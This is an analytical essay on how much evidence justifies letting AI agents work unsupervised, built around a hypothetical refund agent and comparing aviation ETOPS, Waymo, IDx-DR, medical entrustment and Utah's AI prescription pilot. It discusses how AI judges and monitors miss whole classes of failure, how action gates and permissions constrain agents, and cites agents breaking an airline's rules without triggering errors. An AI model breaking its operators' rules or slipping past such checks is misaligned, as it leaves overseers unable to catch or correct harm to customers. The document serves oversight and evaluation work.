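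Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it against the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. A refund agent fits this exception fairly well, because the company can replay old requests through many copies of the agent at once, perhaps 1.5 million requests in a few days.

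That is a good reason not to apply the 1993 results to agents without thinking. But the company would need four years of old requests, and someone would have to check what the agent did with each one. The replay would also have to imitate the company's systems closely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed real traffic to forecast how often models would misbehave after release, and its largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. A leak may well depend on such differences, such as which records the agent's tools can open. Even with a perfect copy of the environment, the paper's worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

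### Starting from what is already known

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian inference also uses what the company knew before the test. The company starts with a probability, called a prior, for each possibility, and then gives more weight to the possibilities that made the evidence likely.

Suppose the company thinks its agent is either good, with one severe error per million requests, or bad, with ten, and gives the two even odds. The agent then handles 100,000 requests, 100 days' work, without a severe error. A good agent would manage this 90% of the time and a bad one 37% of the time, so

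**chance that the agent is good = (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 71%**

If the company had started out 90% sure that the agent was good, it would now be 96% sure, while a starting point of 10% would have risen only to 21%. For errors this rare, 100 days of evidence changes the answer less than the choice of prior does. Littlewood and Strigini found that the prior matters in the same way on a larger scale. An observer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours only if they gave that nearly even odds before the test began.

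The obvious source of a prior is the record of earlier agents. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. For someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If five earlier agents all met the severe limit, the next one has a six-in-seven chance of meeting it.

Even this is generous, because the company can count an earlier agent as a success only if it knows that the agent met the limit, which would have taken 1.5 million clean requests for each agent. The formula also assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Princeton's results suggest caution here too, since some new models were no more reliable than the ones they replaced.

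An earlier agent's record can still be useful. If that agent used the same tools and permissions as the new one and leaked nothing in 500,000 requests, the company has learned something about the tools and permissions, even if it has learned little about the new model.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then fills in the rest of the prior as pessimistically as that belief allows.

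Suppose the refund company can justify 80% confidence that its agent makes at most one severe error per million requests. In the most pessimistic case, the rate is exactly one in a million if the company is right and just over the limit of two in a million if it is wrong. Because those rates are hard to tell apart, the company needs 1.5 million requests without a severe error to raise its confidence from 80% to 95%. In this case, its prior confidence saves almost no testing.

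### When failures come together

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but copies of an agent that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If an unusual kind of order leads one copy to expose payment records, it will probably lead the others to do the same, and a sale that produces many such orders could cause many leaks in one day.

When errors come in bursts, a clean record looks better than it is. If severe errors average two per million requests but arrive in bursts of 20, a burst starts only once in ten million requests. The company would then need 30 million clean requests, which would take 82 years, to show that its agent meets the limit.

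Repeating the same test has a similar problem. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a language model read the same documents many times and found that the errors in its readings had a correlation of about 0.72. Treating 32 readings as independent led to badly overconfident conclusions: ranges that should have contained the right answer about 94% of the time contained it only 26% of the time. For *m* repeats with correlation ρ, Bara gives a standard correction:

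**number of independent trials they are worth = *m* ÷ (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))**

At a correlation of 0.72, 32 readings give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and more readings would add almost nothing. Princeton's 955 runs consisted of 191 tasks, each repeated five times. If their failures were as strongly correlated as Bara's reading errors, the runs would be equivalent to about 246 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no observed failures would be 1.2% instead of 0.31%. This is a rough guide, because the correction is exact for a different kind of error and nobody has measured the correlation for refunds.

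Switching between models helps somewhat, but different models still tend to make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. In three of its four data sets, the correlation between errors was about 0.9 for two answers from the same model and nearly 0.6 for answers from different models.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately made many of the same mistakes. Coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the versions had confused two ways of drawing a circle around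 three points. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A company can reasonably use several models to reduce errors, but it can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail.

Even a slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound they place on a program's failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a program that passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests were independent, an assessor could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below 47 in a million. If the assessor allowed a 0.35% chance that the results were positively correlated, and assumed the worst about everything else, that bound would rise to 10%.

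Under the same approach, more clean tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. A very long clean record may mean that the program is excellent, but it may also mean that every test was easy or that the testers were missing failures. A few early failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation. Real assessors need not be this pessimistic, but they need a separate reason to believe that their tests could have exposed a failure.

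### When the work changes

A test result also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose the refund agent makes routine errors on 0.2% of ordinary requests and 5% of disputed ones. If one request in 20 is disputed, its overall error rate is 0.44%, well within the limit. If disputes rise to one in five after Christmas, the rate rises to 1.16%, which is over the limit even though the agent has not changed.

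The estimate can be wrong in either direction, because the work may get easier or harder. But a company that expands an agent's role will usually have tested it on the easier work. If clerks handled the disputed requests during the trial, even a long record will contain almost no evidence of how well the agent handles them. The company should count disputed requests separately and require 300 without an error before it lets the agent handle them alone. If one request in 20 is disputed, that would take six days.

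### Failures that nobody notices

Missed errors make an agent look safer than it is. If the clerk notices only half of the agent's errors of each kind, the company needs twice as many clean requests, which means 600 for the routine limit and three million (more than eight years' worth) for the severe one.

A company might use another AI model as a judge, which is much cheaper than a clerk. But a judge can also flag correct decisions, which makes the agent look worse than it is. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of mistake:

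**share flagged = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true error rate**

Suppose the judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct refunds. It would then flag 2% of a perfect agent's decisions and 2.88% of the decisions of an agent right at the 1% limit. That gap is small enough that a slight mistake about the judge's accuracy matters. If its false-alarm rate is really 1%, an agent with twice the permitted errors would have only 2.78% of its decisions flagged, and would pass. At the severe limit, the share flagged would rise only from 2% to 2.0002%, a difference too small to be useful.

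To find the judge's error rates, people must check a sample of its verdicts by hand. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates on one agent do not in general apply to another. The company may therefore have to repeat the check whenever it changes the agent.

A checker that always misses the same kind of failure is worse. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based program and a panel of AI judges together caught 97%. If the company's checker cannot detect leaks of payment records, the record will show none, however many occur.

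Real agents fail in ways their operators have not thought to look for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed eight weeks of failures in one working agent system. Thousands of tests did not prevent any of the new kinds of failure, although they stopped 87% of those failures from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. Reading a sample of the logs would be a good way for the refund company to find routine errors, but the sample would almost never include a severe one.

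The company also has to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs that only count failures can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the logs cautiously.

### Can good design replace trials?

Engineers judge a bridge by how it was built as well as by how many lorries have crossed it. Similarly, one might expect that knowing how an agent was built would shorten its trial.

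A developer's good practices are only weak evidence that a system is reliable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Restrictions on what the agent can do are much better evidence. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied agents that broke an airline's rules without triggering any error message. Its remedy is a gate, ordinary code that checks each action before it happens and blocks the ones known to be forbidden. Unlike the model, the gate applies the same rule the same way on every run.

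Suppose the refund company puts a gate in front of its payment records. A leak now happens only if the agent attempts one and the gate fails to stop it. Testers send 3,000 forbidden requests to the gate, and it stops them all, so by the rule of three it fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. The agent then handles 1,500 ordinary requests without attempting a leak, so it attempts one at most once in 500 requests. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most two leaks per million requests, which is the company's limit. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both together hold with about 90%. A test that would have taken four years now takes a day and a half, plus an automated test of the gate.

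This is a large saving, but the multiplication assumes that the gate is no more likely to fail on the agent's real attempts than on the testers' requests. Butler and Finelli warn against this sort of assumption, because no practical amount of testing can confirm it for very rare failures. The agent might attempt a leak only in odd situations that the testers never imagined, and the gate may not recognise those attempts. The agent might also reach the records by a route that doesn't pass through the gate.

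The company can rely less on that assumption by giving the agent an account that cannot read payment records. It then depends on a few permission settings, which an engineer can inspect directly. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends building systems this way, with few interacting parts and simple failure modes, so that someone can analyse them. An agent with a dozen tools and a general command line has many interacting parts and can fail in complicated ways.

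Gates and permission settings don't help with severe errors that nobody thought to block. For those, the company still needs its 1.5 million clean requests.

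## How machines were cleared to run unattended

The refund company can't wait four years to find out whether its agent leaks payment records. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices have had the same problem, because the worst failures of these machines are also too rare to test for, but they have still let some machines work where nobody could step in.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

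A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it has to land before the other fails, because the pilots on board can't repair an engine in flight. For decades, US rules kept these airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine speed. Flights beyond that limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised the limit in steps, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, 180 minutes in 1988 and 207 minutes on some North Pacific flights in 2000, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The 2007 rule opened more routes beyond 180 minutes.

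The main evidence is how often engines stop in flight. The airworthiness standard, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, normally requires the same combination of aircraft and engine to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours across the world's airlines. It then sets a maximum 12-month average shutdown rate for each limit.

| Permitted diversion time | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
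|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

Besides keeping the shutdown count low, the manufacturer must look for the cause of each shutdown and, with some exceptions, show that it has a fix. An aircraft with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can be approved for 120 minutes only if the listed fixes would bring the rate down to 0.02.

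The FAA approves each airline separately from the aircraft. Under the guidance that preceded the 2007 rule, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and a year of flying those before moving to 180-minute ones. The FAA also monitors the shutdown rate of the world fleet. If the rate rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can withdraw the aircraft's approval by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding safety order.

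Aviation also has a much stricter target, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such failures are far too rare to count. Engine shutdowns are more common and usually harmless, so the FAA can count those instead, and a simple calculation connects the two rates. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 0.00002 chance of stopping in any given hour. If one stops three hours from an airport, the other has three hours in which to stop as well:

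**2 × 0.00002 × (3 × 0.00002) = 2.4 double failures per billion flight hours**

This is a worst case because it places the aircraft at its maximum distance from an airport for the whole flight. The FAA used its own risk model, but the principle is similar.

Multiplying the two engines' failure probabilities is valid only if the engines fail independently, and they don't if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. ETOPS maintenance programmes therefore have special procedures for "dual maintenance", meaning the same work on both engines. Aircraft also divert for medical emergencies and fires, and a cargo hold's fire suppression has to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

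With the Boeing 777, the FAA began to accept designs with no service record. The manufacturer had to show that the aircraft was free of the design flaws that had caused trouble in earlier ones, and then put it through demanding ground and flight tests. This worked because engineers had decades of engine failures to learn from. Agent developers know of far fewer causes of failure.

### Driverless cars

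In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars were safe. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

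California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate crashes and order recalls but does not approve driving software in advance, so much of the judgement before launch falls to the company. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, says it decides whether each software release is ready and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable.

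By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
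| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's mileage, but that distance still can't establish much about deaths alone, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over it. Like the FAA, Waymo gets stronger evidence from a more common event.

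Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that NHTSA requires. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. They exclude freeways and are weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

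The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. Their injury-crash rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 across its five areas. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it compares itself with all drivers because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. For single incidents, it uses a model of an attentive driver instead. When one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. That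 estimate may well be right, but it comes from Waymo's own model. NHTSA opened an investigation into the collision.

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the data gets much snow. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so it isn't a record of the current version alone.

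A good crash record can also hide dangerous driving. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 similar cases. The injury figures included none of these cases because the cars had not hit any children. Waymo recalled its software that December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

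California's treatment of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, shows how quickly a regulator can withdraw permission. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe, that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, and that the company had at first left the dragging out of its account. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

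### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. IDx-DR uses photographs of a patient's eyes to determine whether the patient needs to see a specialist, and no clinician has to check the result. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

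*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. The software could not change during the trial. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the study, but an outside firm held the software and the results so that IDx could not access either. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin provided the correct answers, using wider and better photographs taken by specialists.

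The system flagged 87.2% of diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). Both estimates exceeded the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which was high enough to conclude that sensitivity exceeded the 75% floor used in the trial's statistical test, but not to firmly establish 85%. If the system had been wrong about all 40 patients without a complete grading from the readers, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

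The system flagged 173 of the 198 patients with disease (87%), including 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. Most of the cases it missed were milder. A nearly identical version had scored 97% in the laboratory, and the ten-point difference is a good reason to test a system where people will use it.

The FDA's permission for IDx-DR covers only adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it does not extend to other eye diseases. The system did not flag six of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* put it in Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can order a recall.

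Few medical AI products have had comparable testing. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 authorised devices, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials (trials that follow patients forward in time), and researchers had tested only three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The IDx-DR trial measured whether diagnoses were correct, but did not follow patients to see whether the system saved their sight.

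The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI in them, but MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that none used generative AI, the technology behind today's agents. In August, the agency published a discussion paper on how it might assess devices that do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the discussion paper's two scales of risk. The first is how independently a device acts, from giving information, to directing an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do.

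According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the evidence could also include "shadow deployment", in which a device runs in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should decide what counts as a pass.

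The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* only raises questions so far, and states that it is not guidance and does not change policy. An FDA pilot called TEMPO already lets some companies offer devices without the usual authorisation and collect data from real use. One participant uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

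### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Aircraft engines, Waymo's cars and IDx-DR each do one job under defined conditions. An agent with a browser and a command line can attempt almost anything, so a good record on one task may be very weak evidence of how it will do on the next. The refund agent's record is better evidence because the agent handles one kind of request for one company.

Engine failures are also easy to count because people can readily agree on whether an engine has stopped. Many of a general-purpose agent's failures are harder to count, since two competent people may disagree about whether a market report is wrong. Wrong refunds are fairly easy to count. For leaks, the refund company could follow the FAA's approach and count blocked attempts to open payment records, which should happen often enough to measure. It should also find the cause of each attempt, as an engine manufacturer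 would.

The aviation and medical approvals apply to a particular design. An agent usually runs on a model that belongs to another company, which may change or retire it. The FDA has the same concern about medical devices, and Arnold & Porter report that the agency is asking how manufacturers should detect such changes. The refund company can keep using one version of the model, if the developer allows this. Waymo changes its software often but reviews each release, and a company able to do such reviews could take that approach instead.

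Almost no agents are subject to compulsory incident reporting. Data-breach laws would probably require the refund company to disclose a leak, but it doesn't have to report wrong refunds or blocked attempts. Companies therefore can't pool their experience as airlines do. If 100 companies ran the same refund agent with the same tools and permissions, together they would handle enough requests to test the limit on severe errors in 15 days, instead of the four years one company would need. However, pooling the requests wouldn't make them independent.

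### As good as a human, better, or an absolute limit?

The argument for requiring a machine only to match a human is that waiting also does harm. If Waymo's figures hold, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of average human drivers. If a regulator insisted on near-perfection, more people would be hurt in the meantime.

A self-driving car that was only as safe as the average driver would probably put people who drive sober and pay attention at more risk than driving themselves. A fault in Waymo's software can also make thousands of cars pass school buses illegally, whereas a bad driver's mistake involves only one car. Both are good reasons to require self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, but neither determines how much safer.

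Human performance can also be a poor guide to what is acceptable. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. A system that had only to match the lowest of these rates could miss two-thirds of cases. The FDA instead judged IDx-DR against fixed targets. But a fixed target can be too strict if the alternative is no care at all. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

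The refund company can compare its clerks and its agent directly on routine errors by giving both the same 2,000 past requests. An agent with a 0.8% error rate would meet the company's 1% limit, but customers would still be worse off if the clerks' error rate was only 0.3%. The company should also test the agent with a clerk reviewing its work, since that is the arrangement the company proposes to end.

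The company can't make this comparison for severe errors, because it doesn't know how often its clerks leak payment records either, and finding out would take as many requests as it would for the agent. The only practical standard for these errors is an absolute limit, which the company has to base on how much harm it and its customers could bear. A low rate of wrong refunds shouldn't excuse a leak, just as a low crash rate didn't stop NHTSA from investigating Waymo over school buses.

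## How human professionals are granted independence

Every year, hospitals let thousands of junior doctors start working unsupervised, for example by covering a night shift alone. They don't first require each doctor to treat 1.5 million patients without a serious error, and they could not collect that evidence any more than the refund company can. They rely partly on senior doctors having watched the trainees work. They also rely on things that come with any human employee, such as a career to protect, few of which come with an agent.

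### Supervision for each task

In medical training, entrustment is the decision to let a trainee do a specific task at a stated level of supervision. Olle ten Cate, a specialist in medical education, built the idea around "entrustable professional activities", whole pieces of work such as admitting a patient or handing over a ward at the end of a shift. His scale has five levels. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent.

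| Level | The trainee | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches but does not act | Sees requests and the clerks' decisions, and pays nothing |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor in the room | Prepares each refund for a clerk to approve |
| 3 | Acts alone, with a supervisor close at hand | Pays refunds while a clerk is on call and checks them soon afterwards |
| 4 | Acts without supervision | Pays refunds; the company looks at results later |
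| 5 | Supervises others | Checks refunds that other agents propose |

A trainee has a separate level for each task rather than an overall level. A doctor might be at level 4 for putting in a drip and level 2 for doing a lumbar puncture. The refund agent could likewise be at level 4 for $30 refunds to the original card, level 2 for disputed requests and level 1 for changes to customer records.

The scale resembles the five user roles that Feng and his colleagues describe, but hospitals assign the levels differently. Feng's group suggested testing how little help an agent needs, while a supervisor deciding whether a trainee may act alone also considers how sick the patient is, how quickly help could arrive and how well she knows the trainee. Ten Cate also separates on-the-spot decisions, which cover one patient on one night, from formal ones, in which a committee reviews many observations and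 grants standing permission. A company could likewise let the agent clear a backlog alone on one busy Saturday without committing to do so every Saturday.

### Knowing when to ask for help

In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, Ten Cate and Carrie Chen (2020) name five qualities that supervisors look for in a trainee. Agency here means taking initiative and responsibility for the work. Reliability means being conscientious and predictable, integrity means telling the truth and putting the patient first, and capability means knowledge and skill. Humility means recognising one's limits, asking for help and accepting correction.

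Capability is the easiest of these to examine, but it isn't enough to justify independence, because no trainee has seen everything. A doctor on a night shift will eventually meet a case she can't handle while her supervisor is asleep at home. This happens less often if she is more skilled, but when it does, whether anyone is harmed depends largely on whether she calls her supervisor.

Suppose one refund agent gets 8 requests in 1,000 wrong and never asks for help. A second agent would get 20 wrong on its own, but it refers the 50 requests it is least sure of to a clerk, and these include 16 of the 20. If the clerk decides all 50 correctly, only four errors remain, and the company should prefer the second agent even though it is less skilled. But if the clerk catches only half of those 16 errors, 12 remain in total, and the company should prefer the first agent.

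Of the measures in Princeton's tests, discrimination comes closest to measuring humility. It compares an agent's confidence when it succeeds with its confidence when it fails. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard scored barely above chance on this measure.

### Do supervisors judge well?

US training programmes rate doctors on "milestones", a scale on which one level means ready for unsupervised practice. Rating a doctor at that level is close to an entrustment decision, and researchers have compared the ratings with what happened to the doctors' later patients.

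Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, followed nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' overall ratings of the doctors showed no such relationship with deaths. Kendrick and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes*, also found no relationship between ratings and either complications or deaths among the patients of about 700 surgeons.

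Supervisors may still be able to recognise a dangerous trainee despite this result. The comparison excludes the worst trainees, whom programmes hold back or dismiss, and raters give most of the rest similar scores. But the result suggests that experienced judgement is a poor substitute for measurement. A manager's impression of the refund agent after a month is unlikely to be better than a senior surgeon's impression of a trainee after five years.

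### What else stands behind a professional

Patients can rely on a medical licence because the doctor who treats them is the same person who passed the exams and completed the supervised training. A developer can replace an agent's model and keep the name, so a licence for an agent would have to specify the version, the tools and the setting, much like the autonomy certificates that Feng and his co-authors propose. Ten thousand copies of a licensed agent can build up a record far faster than any doctor, but they also share any fault, which can therefore harm many more people than one careless doctor could.

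Reputation and liability work through a person's interests. A surgeon knows that if she harms patients, she may lose referrals, then a lawsuit, then a licence that took more than ten years to earn. An agent has no savings or career to lose, so unlike the sexist employer in Potter's example, it has no sanctions to fear. Any penalty has to fall on the company that built or runs it, and the developer of a model with millions of users may hardly notice one refund company's complaint.

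Withdrawing a licence also protects patients directly, even if the threat of losing it deterred no one. This protection is easier to enforce with agents, because a company can cut off every copy of its agent within minutes, while a doctor who loses her licence in one state may find work in another.

Colleagues also catch many mistakes. A pharmacist who questions a strange dose knows the work and has no stake in the doctor being right. The refund company's clerks do the same for its AI agent until the company replaces them with more copies of the same model, which would tend to miss the same mistakes.

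Supervisors can also predict people's mistakes more easily because they are human themselves. A senior doctor has been a tired junior and can guess what a tired junior will get wrong. She can also assume that someone who can calculate a child's dose can read a clock. No supervisor has experience of being a language model, so an agent's failures are harder to foresee. Most of the agents tested at Princeton coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded their instructions, which is roughly the reverse of what a manager would expect from a clerk.

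### Proposals to license AI

Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, including ten Cate, apply entrustment to AI tools that help run medical education, for example by screening applications to medical school, in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). They would judge a tool separately for each task on its ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles), and they propose an entrustment scale for AI. Mayer and co-authors use the same three criteria for trust at work. Deciding task by task also suits AI agents. Benevolence is as hard to observe in these tools as in the refund agent, so a medical school would probably have to check whether the tool's decisions were fair instead.

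Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2025 that regulators should treat generative AI in health care like a human clinician, requiring a licence and supervision. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out such a scheme in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, the university's health-policy institute, using the example of an AI in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors.

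The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then see a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two, under continuous monitoring, and a new federal office would run the licensing system.

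The main difficulty is the exam. When a person passes it, the examiners can also be almost certain that she has spent years around patients, remembers what one told her ten minutes ago, and notices when a husband answers every question put to his wife. Nobody tests for these abilities because practically every candidate has them. A model might pass without them, perhaps partly because its training data included similar questions. Gray and colleagues found a link between exam scores and patients' survival among people who had all completed the same kind of training, and that link may not hold for a model without that training.

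The exam could still rule out a model that doesn't know the pharmacology. Examiners could also test a model on 100,000 simulated patients, far more than any graduate could see. An exam designed for AI should probably be much longer than the human one and cover things too basic to ask a doctor.

Bergman and his co-authors include the supervised period so that they don't rely on exams alone. Bergman also wants each health system to test an AI on its own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, to show that good results from a vendor don't guarantee good results locally. But renewal every year or two looks slow for software that its developer may change every month. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians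 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah is already trying something like the supervised period, but without the exams. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask software from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

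The stages of review appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce has since set similar stages for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. Legion's limits are based on the number of requests rather than the number of patients, as Doctronic's are.

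| Stage | What doctors review | Agreement Legion must reach |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every case, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | Over 98% |
| Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | Over 99% |
| After that | A monthly sample (5–10% of renewals for Doctronic) | No figure given |

Doctronic's protocol lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Even if 1,250 patients had no harmful renewals, that would show only that the software harms fewer than about one patient in 400, by the rule of three.

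Legion's first pass mark allows four disagreements in 250. Software that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time would pass about one time in eight. The next 1,000 cases would almost certainly reveal the higher disagreement rate, but by then patients would already have the drugs.

The agreement covers 192 medicines. Doctronic's software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Local clinicians removed several riskier drugs before launch. Even so, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed in May removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before every renewal of certain blood thinners.

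### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, the software recommended renewing 720 of every 1,000 requests and referred the other 280 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information on the other 9%, about 65 cases, so a second doctor reviewed those. At least one doctor was satisfied with 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about 22 that neither accepted.

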